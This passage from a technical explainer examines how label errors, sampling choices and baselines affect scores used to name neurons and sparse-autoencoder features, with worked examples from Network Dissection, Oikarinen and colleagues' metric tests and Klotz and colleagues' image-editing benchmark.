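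Researchers could run the ADE20K images through the bird classifier's network as it was before training on birds. If the same unit already matched "pool table", the match is left over from earlier training. If the match appeared only after training on birds, the unit more likely responds to something that pool tables and birds have in common, such as a patch of bright, even colour.

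## How wrong and missing labels change the result

Even if the vocabulary contains the right word for a unit, annotators may overlook some examples of the concept and mark other things by mistake. When ADE20K's annotator labelled the same images twice, 17.6% of the pixels received a different label. Such errors lower the scores of good explanations, and some also change which explanation scores highest.

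### A perfect unit and imperfect labels

Suppose a unit fires on every armchair pixel and nowhere else. Annotators miss a fraction *m* of those pixels and wrongly mark other pixels as "armchair", adding a fraction *e* of the concept's true size. If the true size is 1, the unit's active area is 1, the labels cover 1 − *m* + *e*, and the two overlap on 1 − *m*. The union is 1 + *e*, because the active area already includes the pixels that the annotators missed. Therefore

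IoU = (1 − *m*)/(1 + *e*) and F1 = 2(1 − *m*)/(2 − *m* + *e*).

With *m* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, the IoU is 0.73 and the F1 is 0.84, although the unit makes no mistakes.

Label errors can also make a unit look broader or narrower than it is. When a neuron detects most of a concept but the concept explains little of its firing, Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neuron represents something more general or several unrelated things. The opposite pattern suggests something more specific, such as French nouns instead of French. But if annotators miss half the armchairs, the label explains only 50% of the firing of a unit that detects armchairs perfectly, and the unit looks too broad. If they mark twice the correct area, the same unit detects only 50% of the labelled pixels and looks too narrow.

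For an imperfect unit, the damage depends on the size of the concept. Random omissions reduce the labelled area *C* and the overlap *B* by the same proportion but leave the active area *A* unchanged, so

IoU = (1 − *m*)*B* / (*A* + (1 − *m*)(*C* − *B*)).

Suppose a unit is active on 500 pixels, 400 of them on a concept that covers 5,000. If 20% of the concept's pixel labels are missing at random, the IoU falls only from 0.078 to 0.077. If the concept covers only 100 pixels and the unit is active on 80 of them, the same omissions reduce the IoU from 0.154 to 0.124. With a fixed threshold like that of Network Dissection, random omissions therefore affect small or rare concepts the most.

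### When the wrong concept wins

Suppose a unit activates on exactly the armchair area in a dataset. Annotators labelled all seats, including armchairs, as "seat", but labelled only half of the armchair area as "armchair". If seats cover 1.6 times the area of armchairs, the unit's IoU is 0.5 with "armchair" and 1/1.6 = 0.625 with "seat", so the method labels it a seat detector.

In general, a fully labelled broader concept that is *r* times as large wins whenever

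*r* < (1 + *e*)/(1 − *m*).

With the milder errors of the first example (*m* = 0.2, *e* = 0.1), a concept up to 37% larger than the correct one would still outscore it and become the neuron's label. A narrower concept can also outscore the correct one. If half of the armchair area is unlabelled, "leather armchair" with complete labels scores higher than "armchair" as long as leather armchairs make up more than half of the armchair area.

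Switching from IoU to F1 doesn't help. Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that F1 equals 2 × IoU/(1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order. Here "seat" still scores higher, with an F1 of 0.77 against 0.67 for "armchair". The share of concept detected is higher for the right name, at 1.00 for "armchair" and 0.63 for "seat", because it ignores pixels without a label. But it is also 1.00 for "leather armchair", so it doesn't distinguish the correct concept from one that is too narrow.

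### Errors that follow the context

Annotators are more likely to miss objects that are small, distant or partly hidden. Suppose near cars make up 70% of the car area in a dataset and distant cars 30%. Unit U fires on all cars and unit V only on near ones.

| Labels | IoU of unit U with "car" | IoU of unit V with "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 30% missing at random | 0.70 | 0.54 |
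| All distant cars missing | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Random omissions lower both scores but leave unit U ahead. When the annotators miss the distant cars, the unit that also misses them gets a perfect score. More images would not correct this if the same people labelled them.

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) simulates label errors that are more common where annotators were less confident. CUB's workers rated their confidence in each bird attribute from 1 to 4, and the study corrupted labels with a probability of 0.1 at the highest rating, 0.2 at the next, and so on. Its purpose was to train models that tolerate noise, but researchers could also use the procedure to test a unit's name by corrupting the labels many times, naming the unit again each time, and counting how often the name changes. This would reveal names that depend on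 doubtful labels, but not errors that the workers made with confidence.

### Deleting half the labels and doubling them

A metric is of little use if a large change in the labels leaves the score where it was. Oikarinen and colleagues check for this with two tests. Each starts with a unit and its correct concept:

- In the *missing-labels test*, each positive label has a 50% chance of being deleted.
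- In the *extra-labels test*, randomly chosen inputs without the concept receive the label until there are about twice as many positive labels as before.

The first test imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The second imitates one that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that fires only on dogs. The score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescale each metric from 0 to 1 and count the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if that share exceeds 90% on both tests, for real units and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

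The real units came from eight settings, including image classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places365, models of bird attributes, and two sizes of GPT-2. Some were output units, whose intended concept is known. For hidden units, the researchers took the concept with the highest IoU as correct.

The paper treats the unit's firing as the truth, so "recall" is the share of the unit's firing that the concept explains, and "precision" is the share of the concept's occurrences that the unit detects. The "inverse" version of a metric treats the label as the truth instead. The table gives the average results for real units.

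| Metric | Score fell after deleting half the labels | Score fell after doubling the labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Share of firing explained ("recall") | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
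| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, strongest and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Rank correlation, strongest and random inputs | 80.0% | 59.8% | No |
| Share of concept detected ("precision") | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Difference in mean activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
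| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Rank correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |

AUC is the probability that a random active input has a higher label value than a random inactive one, with ties counting half. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the cut-off on the label value changes. WPMI, a score from information theory, passes or fails depending on its settings. Inverse AUPRC fails only for simulated units whose concept occurs in about half of the inputs.

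People who judge only a unit's top images are measuring the share of firing explained. Doubling the labels never lowered this share, because extra labels can only add to the overlap.

Random subsets are an artificial substitute for narrower concepts, so the researchers repeated the tests on one ImageNet classifier using real subclasses and superclasses from WordNet. The same five metrics passed the repeated tests.

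In the output layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, deleting half the labels lowered F1 and IoU for only 57% of units, compared with 99% for correlation. This is probably because the threshold left these units active on few images compared with the number labelled. If a unit fires on 18 images, 12 of them among the 100 that have the label, its IoU is 0.11. Deleting half the labels should lower it to about 0.10, but if 8 of the 12 shared labels survive, it rises to 0.13. A metric that passes on average can therefore still be insensitive to missing labels when the threshold doesn't suit the concept.

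Cosine similarity, one of the five, has the separate weakness that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations changes it, even though the next layer can cancel the constant. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend correlation instead.

### Why rare concepts defeat accuracy and AUC

Most of the failures occur because a concept is usually absent. In ImageNet, each class occurs in 0.1% of images. Accuracy counts an image as an agreement when the unit is silent and the label is absent, and those images determine the score. A unit that never fired would have an accuracy of 99.9% for any ImageNet class.

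For a perfect unit and a concept that occurs in a fraction *p* of inputs, doubling the labels lowers accuracy by *p* and AUC by *p*/(2(1 − *p*)), while IoU always falls by half:

| Inputs with the concept | Accuracy after doubling | AUC after doubling | IoU after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.944 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |

Half of the labels are wrong in every row. AUC doesn't detect the false labels because it compares active inputs with inactive ones, and only a small fraction of the inactive inputs have false labels. Similarly, inverse AUC doesn't detect deleted labels because it compares labelled inputs with unlabelled ones, and the inputs that lost their labels are only a small fraction of the unlabelled group.

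The problem is worst for sparse autoencoders, whose training encourages features to fire rarely. Models of CUB's bird attributes are the easiest case. Each attribute used occurs in at least 5% of the images, and several metrics that failed elsewhere passed in this case.

### Sampling the strongest activations

To save work, many researchers label only a unit's strongest inputs and a few random ones. Correlation passes both tests when calculated on all inputs, but it failed when Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones.

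The false labels in the extra-labels test are on inputs that do not activate the unit, so only the random half of the sample can contain them. For a perfect unit, the probability that at least one of the 25 random inputs has a false label is about

1 − (1 − *p*)²⁵,

or 93% for a concept in 10% of inputs, 22% at 1% and 2.5% at 0.1%. In the simulations, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases, so this accounts for nearly all of the failure. It also helps explain why explanations with very high simulation scores did poorly when Huang and colleagues tested them on other sentences.

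Researchers can still sample strong activations heavily if they correct for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) use *importance sampling*, which chooses the most informative inputs more often and gives them less weight. They use SigLIP, a vision-language model, to estimate how likely each image is to contain the concept, then favour images for which both the activation and SigLIP's estimate are far from average. They weight each sampled image's result by 1/(*Nq*), where *N* is the number of images in the dataset and *q* is the probability of drawing that image, so the average over the sample estimates the average over the whole dataset.

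Importance sampling required about one-thirtieth as many labelled images as uniform sampling for the same error, but its weights can magnify label errors. If an image was 100 times less likely to be drawn than under uniform sampling, one mistaken "yes" for it counts as 100 images with the concept.

### What a passing metric does not establish

Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary conditions, so a metric that passes may still be a bad one. A metric can pass only if deleted or added labels lower its score, and it can't distinguish labels a researcher deleted on purpose from those an annotator forgot. In the armchair example, cosine chooses "seat", as F1 and IoU did, because for yes-or-no data it equals *B*/√(*AC*), which is 0.71 for "armchair" and 0.79 for "seat".

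Missing labels can be a serious problem in tests with generated images. Researchers generate pictures of dogs, for instance, and compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on an existing dataset, which they treat as free of dogs. If they combine 100 generated dogs with the 10,103 Pascal images, 12% of which contain a dog, about 1,212 images with dogs count as negative examples. A perfect dog detector would then have an IoU of 100/1,312, or 0.08. Its share of concept detected would still be 1.00 and its inverse AUC 0.94, although both metrics fail the missing-labels test.

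For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues consider such metrics desirable but not sufficient for generated data. They suggest using a model to label all the images, including those in the existing dataset. Another option is to measure the share of concept detected on generated inputs and the share of firing explained on existing ones, as Huang and colleagues did for text.

### Asking several people

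In the crowdsourcing study, nine Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 300 images for each of five units with clear concepts, such as "lizard". Judged against ImageNet's labels, 13% of individual answers were wrong, even though the study admitted only workers with a long record of approved tasks.

An error rate of 13% is ruinous for a rare concept. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, of which 50 belong to any one class. If raters make mistakes independently and equally often on images with and without the concept, a majority vote gives these results:

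| Raters per image | Correct "yes" labels | False "yes" labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 6,494 |
| 3 | 48 | 2,313 |
| 9 | 50 | 148 |

Even with nine raters, three-quarters of the positive labels would be false. In practice, people probably make fewer mistakes on images that look nothing like the concept, so the share of false labels may be lower.

Bayes' rule makes better use of the answers because it takes into account that the concept is rare. If *π* is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone rates it, and *η* is the error rate, then after *y* "yes" and *n* "no" answers the odds that it does are

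*π*/(1 − *π*) × ((1 − *η*)/*η*)^(*y* − *n*).

With *π* = 0.01 and *η* = 0.13, two "yes" answers raise the probability to only 31%, and a third raises it to 75%. The study uses these probabilities as labels, so uncertain images count for less than certain ones. It also tried using SigLIP's estimate for each image as the starting probability. When that estimate is 50%, two "yes" answers raise the probability to 98%. This version reached the same accuracy as the other methods with about a fifth as many ratings.

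Together with importance sampling, the method reduced the cost of scoring one explanation from about $600 to $0.72, which paid for two raters on each of 90 images. At that price, the expected error in the correlation was about 12% with SigLIP's estimates and 16% without them. Paying for more images was generally more useful than paying for a third rater.

The formula assumes that raters' mistakes are independent. If most people mistake another insect for a ground beetle, additional raters will reinforce the error. The crowdsourcing study acknowledges that its corrections can't make up for raters' lack of expertise. Using SigLIP's estimates also adds SigLIP's mistakes.

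### Estimating error rates and auditing disagreements

When researchers can't have several people label the same examples, they can try to estimate the error rates from the data. Rank Pruning, the method of *Learning with Confident Examples* (2017), trains a classifier on the noisy labels and uses its most confident predictions to estimate how many positives are mislabelled as negatives, and how many negatives as positives. The classifier should not use the network under test, or the correction might favour that network's mistakes.

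Known error rates make it possible to correct the counts. Suppose each position with the concept loses its label with probability *m*, and each position without it gains one with probability *f*. If *L* of *n* positions have the label, the estimated number that truly contain the concept is

(*L* − *fn*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

Applying this to the active positions gives a corrected overlap, and applying it to the whole dataset gives a corrected concept size. For rare concepts, the result depends heavily on *f*. For example, with 2,000 labels among a million positions and *m* = 0.2, the estimate falls from 1,252 to 626 when *f* rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

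Confidence intervals don't account for wrong or missing labels. The margins of error that Yan and colleagues derive, for instance, are calculated as if the labels were correct. For the perfect armchair unit with *m* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.1, a larger dataset would bring the measured IoU closer to 0.73 rather than to 1.

A narrow interval is also a poor reason to choose a metric. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, accuracy stabilized fastest as the dataset grew, even for a rare concept. For 10,000 images with the concept in 0.1% of them, their formulas give a margin of 1.4 percentage points for accuracy and 43 points for AUC. But accuracy is precise here mainly because it depends so little on the concept.

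Disagreements between a unit and the labels are good places to look for errors. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) scored SAE features from ESM-2, a model that reads protein sequences one amino acid at a time, against annotations in the protein database Swiss-Prot. Once a feature had a reliable interpretation, they used its activations to suggest missing annotations.

Some disagreements between features and labels come from how broad a label is. One feature studied by Simon and Zou fires on two amino acids in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired outside these domains in the test set, but it fired on only 1.1% of the labelled positions. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as detected if the feature fired anywhere in it, and by this measure the feature detected 100% of the domains. This correction suits features that mark part of a region,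 but the score no longer shows that the feature fires on only two positions in each domain.

An audit can mislead if it covers only disagreements. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 positions and the label covers 900, with 600 positions in both sets, giving an IoU of 0.46. Experts check only the disagreements. They find that 200 of the 400 active but unlabelled positions contain the concept, and that 60 of the 300 labelled positions where the unit was inactive do not. These corrections raise the overlap to 800 and the concept size to 1,040, so the IoU rises to 0.65.

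But the concept may also occur at positions where the unit didn't activate and the annotators didn't label it. If the other million positions contain 500 such cases, the concept covers 1,540 positions and the IoU returns to 0.46. Only 1 in 2,000 of those million positions would contain the concept, so checking a few hundred would probably find none. Researchers need to check a large random sample of them, or use a model that takes little compute to pick out likely cases for experts to check.

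### Which conclusions survive

Comparisons between units on the same concept can survive a lot of random noise. If the errors do not depend on the unit's activation once the true label is known, they multiply every unit's correlation with that concept by the same factor,

(1 − *m* − *f*) × √( *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p*′(1 − *p*′)) ),

where *p* is the true frequency of the concept and *p*′ = (1 − *m*)*p* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the frequency of its label. The scores shrink but, apart from sampling error, the order of the units stays the same. IoU also preserves the order if all units are active on equally many positions and the same images count for each.

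*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) draws on a similar result for classifiers. When the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class, the best classifiers for the noisy and correct labels differ only in their thresholds, so they rank the items in the same order.

Naming a unit requires comparing concepts for that unit, and this comparison is less safe even if annotators make errors at the same rate for every concept. With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.01, the factor is 0.83 for a concept in 10% of inputs, 0.59 at 1%, and 0.24 at 0.1%. A common concept that matches the unit moderately well can therefore score higher than a rare concept that matches it perfectly.

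Noise in training labels does less harm than noise in test labels, because a model can average over random errors as it learns. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) examined networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to predict a class. With 40% noise in CUB's labels, concept accuracy fell from 96.5% to 85.4%. If 40% of the labels in a test set were flipped, even a perfect predictor would be only 60% accurate.

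The crowdsourcing study checked the rankings of five methods for naming units. It scored each method by the correlation between activations and labels, first with labels from SigLIP and then with labels from people. The units came from a ResNet-50 and from a ViT, an image network built like a language model. For the labels from people, every image started with the same 1% probability, so SigLIP did not influence those labels.

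| Naming method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, people | ViT, SigLIP | ViT, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

The study concludes that the ranking of the methods remained stable. This holds for the ViT, where all five kept their ranks although their scores fell by a third to a half. On the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth to second, though its lead over CLIP-Dissect is within the margin of error. Linear Explanations' score fell the most on the ViT. SigLIP's labels may have raised that method's score, because the version tested uses SigLIP to help choose names, but it also ranked first with human labels.

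Absolute scores are hard to interpret without the labels' error rates. An IoU of 0.5 could come from a neuron that matches the concept poorly when the labels are good, or from one that matches it perfectly when half the labels are missing.

Label errors change counts of uninterpretable units just as easily, because these counts depend on how many scores fall below a cut-off. If label errors multiplied every IoU by 0.73, all units with a true IoU between 0.04 and 0.055 would drop below Network Dissection's limit of 0.04. Many units could be in that range, since the mean IoU was 0.059 for the ResNet-18 that Mu and Andreas studied. Missing labels also make some SAE features look uninterpretable. Simon and Zou found a cluster of features that matched no Swiss-Prot concept in their test, but the proteins that activated these features showed that the cluster responds to glycosyltransferases, a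 family of enzymes.

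## Checks that go beyond agreement with labels

Even if every label is correct, a unit can score well on a concept it doesn't detect, because concepts occur together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a ball, 90 of these are of tennis matches, and another 20 tennis photographs show no ball. A unit that fires on every tennis photograph, and on no others, has an F1 of 0.86 with "ball". A ball detector that missed 14 of the balls and fired on 14 photographs without one would get the same score.

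Klotz and colleagues found a case like this in an SAE. They had matched one of its features to COCO's label "sports ball", but the four images that activated it most all showed tennis, and one neither showed a ball nor had the label. Editing the ball out of a tennis photograph might settle what such a feature detects, because a ball detector should then stop firing, whereas more photographs of the same kind would not settle it.

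### Matching groups of features to attributes

Klotz and colleagues built a test on this idea for SAEs trained on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. Each model turns a photograph into one list of numbers, so an SAE feature has a single activation per photograph and no location. The labels are CUB's bird attributes and COCO's object categories, which here also apply to whole photographs. A feature counts as active if its activation is above zero.

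The researchers first need to know which features to watch. An SAE may spread one attribute over several features, so they match each attribute to a group of up to three:

1. List the photographs that have the attribute, and start with an empty group.
2. Find the feature that best matches the list.
3. Add it to the group with a logical OR, so that the group is active on a photograph if at least one of its features is.
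4. If the F1 between the group and the full set of labels has not risen, drop the new feature and stop.
5. Otherwise, cross off the list every photograph on which the new feature fires, and return to step 2.

For step 2, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1. With *A* active photographs, *C* labelled ones and *B* that are both, it is

F₀.₅ = 1.25*B*/(*A* + 0.25*C*),

which penalises firing in the wrong place more than missing a labelled photograph. This suits OR, because a later feature can cover what an earlier one missed but can't cancel a false activation.

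Here is an invented example with 100 labelled photographs:

| Feature | Active photographs | Of these, labelled | F1 | F₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 90 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Y | 55 | 52 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Z | 50 | 45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Choosing the single feature with the highest F1 would select X. The group procedure selects Y, which leaves 48 photographs on the list. If Z fires on 43 of those, the procedure adds it, and the group is then active on 103 photographs, 95 of which are labelled. The group's F1 is 0.94.

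One equation in the paper joins the features with AND, but the algorithm and the later editing test both use OR. With AND, the group of Y and Z would be active on only two photographs and have an F1 of 0.04.

Using OR also limits which attributes a group can represent. Klotz and colleagues use the example of "striped belly" to motivate groups, since an SAE might split it into one feature for stripes and another for the belly. Joining those two with OR would mark every striped bird and every visible belly. OR works when the features divide an attribute into cases, such as striped bellies on sparrows and striped bellies on hawks.

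### Untrained baselines

Picking the best of many features raises the score by chance, just as picking the best of many concepts does. An SAE with 4,096 features has about 11 billion possible groups of three. Klotz and colleagues therefore repeat the matching with an untrained SAE, whose weights are random, and subtract its score. The untrained SAE's score rose steadily as they increased the number of features from 128 to 4,096, on both datasets and with both image models.

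After this subtraction, the greedy procedure still did much better than combining the features with the highest individual F1. In a 2,048-feature SAE trained on COCO, groups of up to ten features scored 0.40 with the greedy procedure and 0.16 with the simple one.

The untrained score reflects more than chance, because an untrained SAE still receives activations from CLIP or DINOv2. These contain a lot of information about the photograph, so some of the SAE's random features may have a slight but real match with "giraffe". Subtracting the untrained score from the trained one shows how much the score improves with training, on average. Checking whether a particular group fits its attribute by luck still requires held-out photographs.

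Untrained SAEs are also useful for testing the metrics themselves. When Klotz and colleagues replaced trained SAEs with an untrained one or with random activations, their matching scores fell clearly. But the established MonoSemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's strongest images are to one another, hardly changed. CKNNA, another established metric, measures whether similar images stay close together in the SAE, and it was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

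Partly random SAEs are a stronger baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) constrained either the directions of an SAE's features or their activation patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 on sparse probing, which uses labels, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Klotz and colleagues did not test such baselines, so it is unclear whether their scores would distinguish partly random SAEs from fully trained ones.

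Another option is to randomise the model that the SAE is trained on. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that SAEs trained on language models with random weights could get explanation scores close to those from trained models. SAEs from the trained model did significantly better than those from the random model on most of the label-based tests in *SAEBench* (2025), but only slightly better on automatic explanations.

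Tests that use labels still need a baseline, though. In the same comparison, probes that used all of a model's activations were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one. A random network preserves information about which words a text contains, and many labels can be predicted from the words alone. A probe accuracy of 84% on a trained model would therefore not be evidence that the model had learned the concept.

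### Photographs that differ in one attribute

For the editing test, Klotz and colleagues made two sets of image pairs with Flux2, an image generator that can edit photographs.

In *synCUB*, each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a breast pattern that goes from solid to spotted. Flux2 edited the original photograph, using a second photograph that showed the desired attribute and an instruction to leave everything else alone. Each pair tests two attributes, the one that appears and the one that disappears. The final set has 2,933 pairs covering 43 attributes.

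Each edit in *synCOCO* removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene. Klotz and colleagues chose not to add objects, because the results would often look implausible, such as a car where a table had been. The set has 2,534 pairs and covers 79 of COCO's 80 categories, all except "mouse", for which every edit failed.

Let *g* be 1 if at least one feature in a group is active and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the researchers subtract *g* before the edit from *g* after it, which gives 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if nothing changes. Averaging over all pairs gives Δ_add for the groups matched to the added attributes and Δ_rem for those matched to the removed ones. The perturbation score, which the paper calls TAPAScore, is

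Δ_add − Δ_rem.

Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the groups for the added attributes switch on 400 times and off 50 times, so Δ_add is 0.35. The groups for the removed attributes switch off 300 times and on 40 times, so Δ_rem is −0.26 and the score is 0.35 − (−0.26) = 0.61. Scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable, because the highest possible score is 2 for synCUB but 1 for synCOCO, where Δ_add is zero by definition.

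A group that responds to the tennis court instead of the ball scores zero on tennis photographs because it stays active after the ball is gone. The untrained SAE and the random activations also scored near zero on both datasets.

### How the researchers checked the edits

The test depends on the quality of the edits. If Flux2 leaves half an umbrella in the picture, an umbrella feature should still fire. Klotz and colleagues trained classifiers on the original photographs and flagged any pair in which a classifier got the edited attribute wrong in either image. This flagged 54% of the synCUB pairs and 72% of the synCOCO pairs, but the classifiers were weak, with an F1 of only 0.42 on edited images.

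Four authors then inspected pairs by eye. For synCOCO, they checked every pair that ended up in the dataset. They rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object remained, and 37% of the flagged pairs they reviewed. For synCUB, they inspected only the flagged pairs and removed 130.

They also mixed 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs from each dataset and judged them again without knowing which were which. In synCUB they rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones. Klotz and colleagues infer that roughly 10% of the unflagged pairs are faulty. The flagged pairs may be a bigger concern, because the 130 removals were about 8% of them, far below the 20.7% rejected in the blind check. The dataset probably still contains some pairs that a stricter reviewer would exclude.

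An edit can also disturb features unrelated to the attribute. This could raise the score, because groups matched to the removed attribute are often active before the edit, and random disturbance would switch many of them off. Klotz and colleagues therefore measured how often groups for untouched attributes changed state. The average rate was 12% on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB, which they consider low.

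Some of the changes on synCUB may be legitimate, since CUB's attributes overlap and a new breast colour can also change the colour of the underparts. But the averages may hide a problem if they include attributes that the photograph never had, because most of the groups for those attributes were inactive and could not switch off. A more informative measure would be how often an active group switches off when its attribute is still in the picture.

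### Larger dictionaries

Klotz and colleagues compared four kinds of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. The table shows how dictionary size affected the results for birds. "Best match" is the size with the highest label-matching score after subtracting the untrained baseline.

| SAE | CLIP, best match | CLIP, response to edits | DINOv2, best match | DINOv2, response to edits |
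|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,048 | Peaks early, then falls sharply | 2,048 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls less sharply |
| BatchTopK | 512 | Closely follows the match | 512 | Fairly stable |
| Matryoshka | 256 | Closely follows the match | 256 | Highest at the largest sizes |
| JumpReLU | 4,096 | Fairly stable | 4,096 | Peaks at 256–512, then falls moderately |

The TopK SAEs on CLIP show why agreement with labels is not enough. As the SAEs grew to 2,048 features, their match with the labels generally improved, but the groups became much worse at responding to edits. The results for CLIP on COCO were similar. Matching improved until about 512 to 1,024 features and then levelled off, but the response to edits declined at larger sizes for three of the four kinds of SAE. With DINOv2, the decline on COCO was mild.

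This may be because features in a large dictionary are narrower. With 4,096 features and 11,788 bird photographs, some features may respond to a single species. A group of three such features could match "spotted breast" well because the species they respond to have spotted breasts, but the group would not activate when Flux2 adds spots to a different species.

Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes as the best compromise, but the evidence is mixed, since the Matryoshka SAEs on DINOv2 responded best at the largest sizes. A better match tended to go with a better response across all the bird SAEs, but across the COCO SAEs the two were almost unrelated when the researchers matched groups and negatively related when they matched single features.

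Treating every activation above zero as equal ignores differences in strength, but this doesn't seem to explain the results. Features chosen by a matching method that accounts for strength responded worse to edits at nearly every size.

### Units whose function is known

Researchers know the right explanation for some units in advance. For example, the "goldfish" output unit in an ImageNet classifier is trained to detect goldfish. Oikarinen and colleagues used such units to test metrics, and they also tested them by deleting and adding labels.

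They paired every unit with every candidate explanation, scored all the pairs with each metric, and checked whether the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones. A thousand output units and a thousand class names give a million pairs, of which only a thousand are correct. They summarized each metric's ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every wrong one and close to 0 for random scores. They chose thresholds on 5% of the units and tested on the rest.

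Correlation scored highest, averaging 0.877 over ten settings, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867 and AUPRC (used as a metric) at 0.841. F1 and IoU both scored 0.814. Correlation calculated on only the strongest inputs and some random ones scored 0.661.

The lead of correlation over F1 varies a lot between settings:

| Units | Source of labels | Correlation | F1 and IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes | Dataset | 1.000 | 0.999 |
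| ImageNet classes and broader categories | Dataset | 0.940 | 0.876 |
| ImageNet classes and broader categories | SigLIP | 0.703 | 0.699 |
| Places365 scenes | Dataset | 0.969 | 0.964 |
| CUB attributes, network trained to predict them | Dataset | 0.888 | 0.639 |
| CUB attributes, probe on CLIP | Dataset | 0.468 | 0.279 |
| Next tokens in GPT-2 XL | Text itself | 0.999 | 0.988 |

The two CUB settings account for about 70% of correlation's average lead. In the other eight settings, the lead averages only 0.02. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that F1 does worse because it requires a threshold, and no single threshold suits all units. CUB's attributes range from fairly rare to very common, which would make this problem worse.

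Broader categories make the test harder. In one setting, the share of firing explained fell from 0.999 to 0.083 after researchers added units and explanations for categories such as "animal" to the ImageNet classes. This measure doesn't penalise names that are too broad, a weakness that a test with only narrow, mutually exclusive names would not have revealed.

The second and third rows use the same units, so they also show the effect of using a model's labels. When SigLIP's labels replaced the dataset's, correlation dropped from 0.940 to 0.703. For these units, the source of the labels mattered far more than the choice between correlation and F1.

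The ranking of metrics may not carry over to hidden units. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may be systematically different. Training pushes an output unit towards one labelled concept, whereas a hidden unit may respond to several things or to one that has no name. Of these settings, the probe on CLIP may be the closest to a hidden unit because it matches its concepts less well, and the best metric scored only 0.468 there.

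The low score also makes it unclear whether the probes' concepts are really "known". A probe trained to detect "yellow belly" may have learned to respond to yellow birds in general. If so, a metric that ranks "yellow breast" higher describes the probe correctly, but the test counts this as an error. The results are a good reason to use correlation when full activation values are available, but they can't confirm that the top-ranked name for a particular hidden unit is right.

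### Removing units

Researchers can use labels and edits to find out what makes a unit fire, and can remove the unit to find out whether the network needs it. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed units from the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network. They then measured how well the network could tell each class of scene from all the others, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

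| Units removed, out of 512 | Accuracy for "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The last column has a different scale, because choosing among 365 classes at random would be right only 0.27% of the time.

Removing four units eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing for ski resorts, and removing 20 eliminated nearly all of it, with hardly any effect on overall accuracy. Across classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

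Network Dissection had named the four units after snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues conclude that the object detection is "not spurious", since each unit matters for particular classes. The experiment shows that the network uses these units, but it is weaker evidence that their names are correct.

If the "snow" unit actually responded to any large, bright, white surface, removing it would damage the recognition of ski resorts just as much, because most ski resorts contain such surfaces. The researchers also chose the four units by how much damage their removal caused and looked at the names afterwards. The names seem sensible for a ski resort, but so would many others, such as "sky", "person" or "fence".

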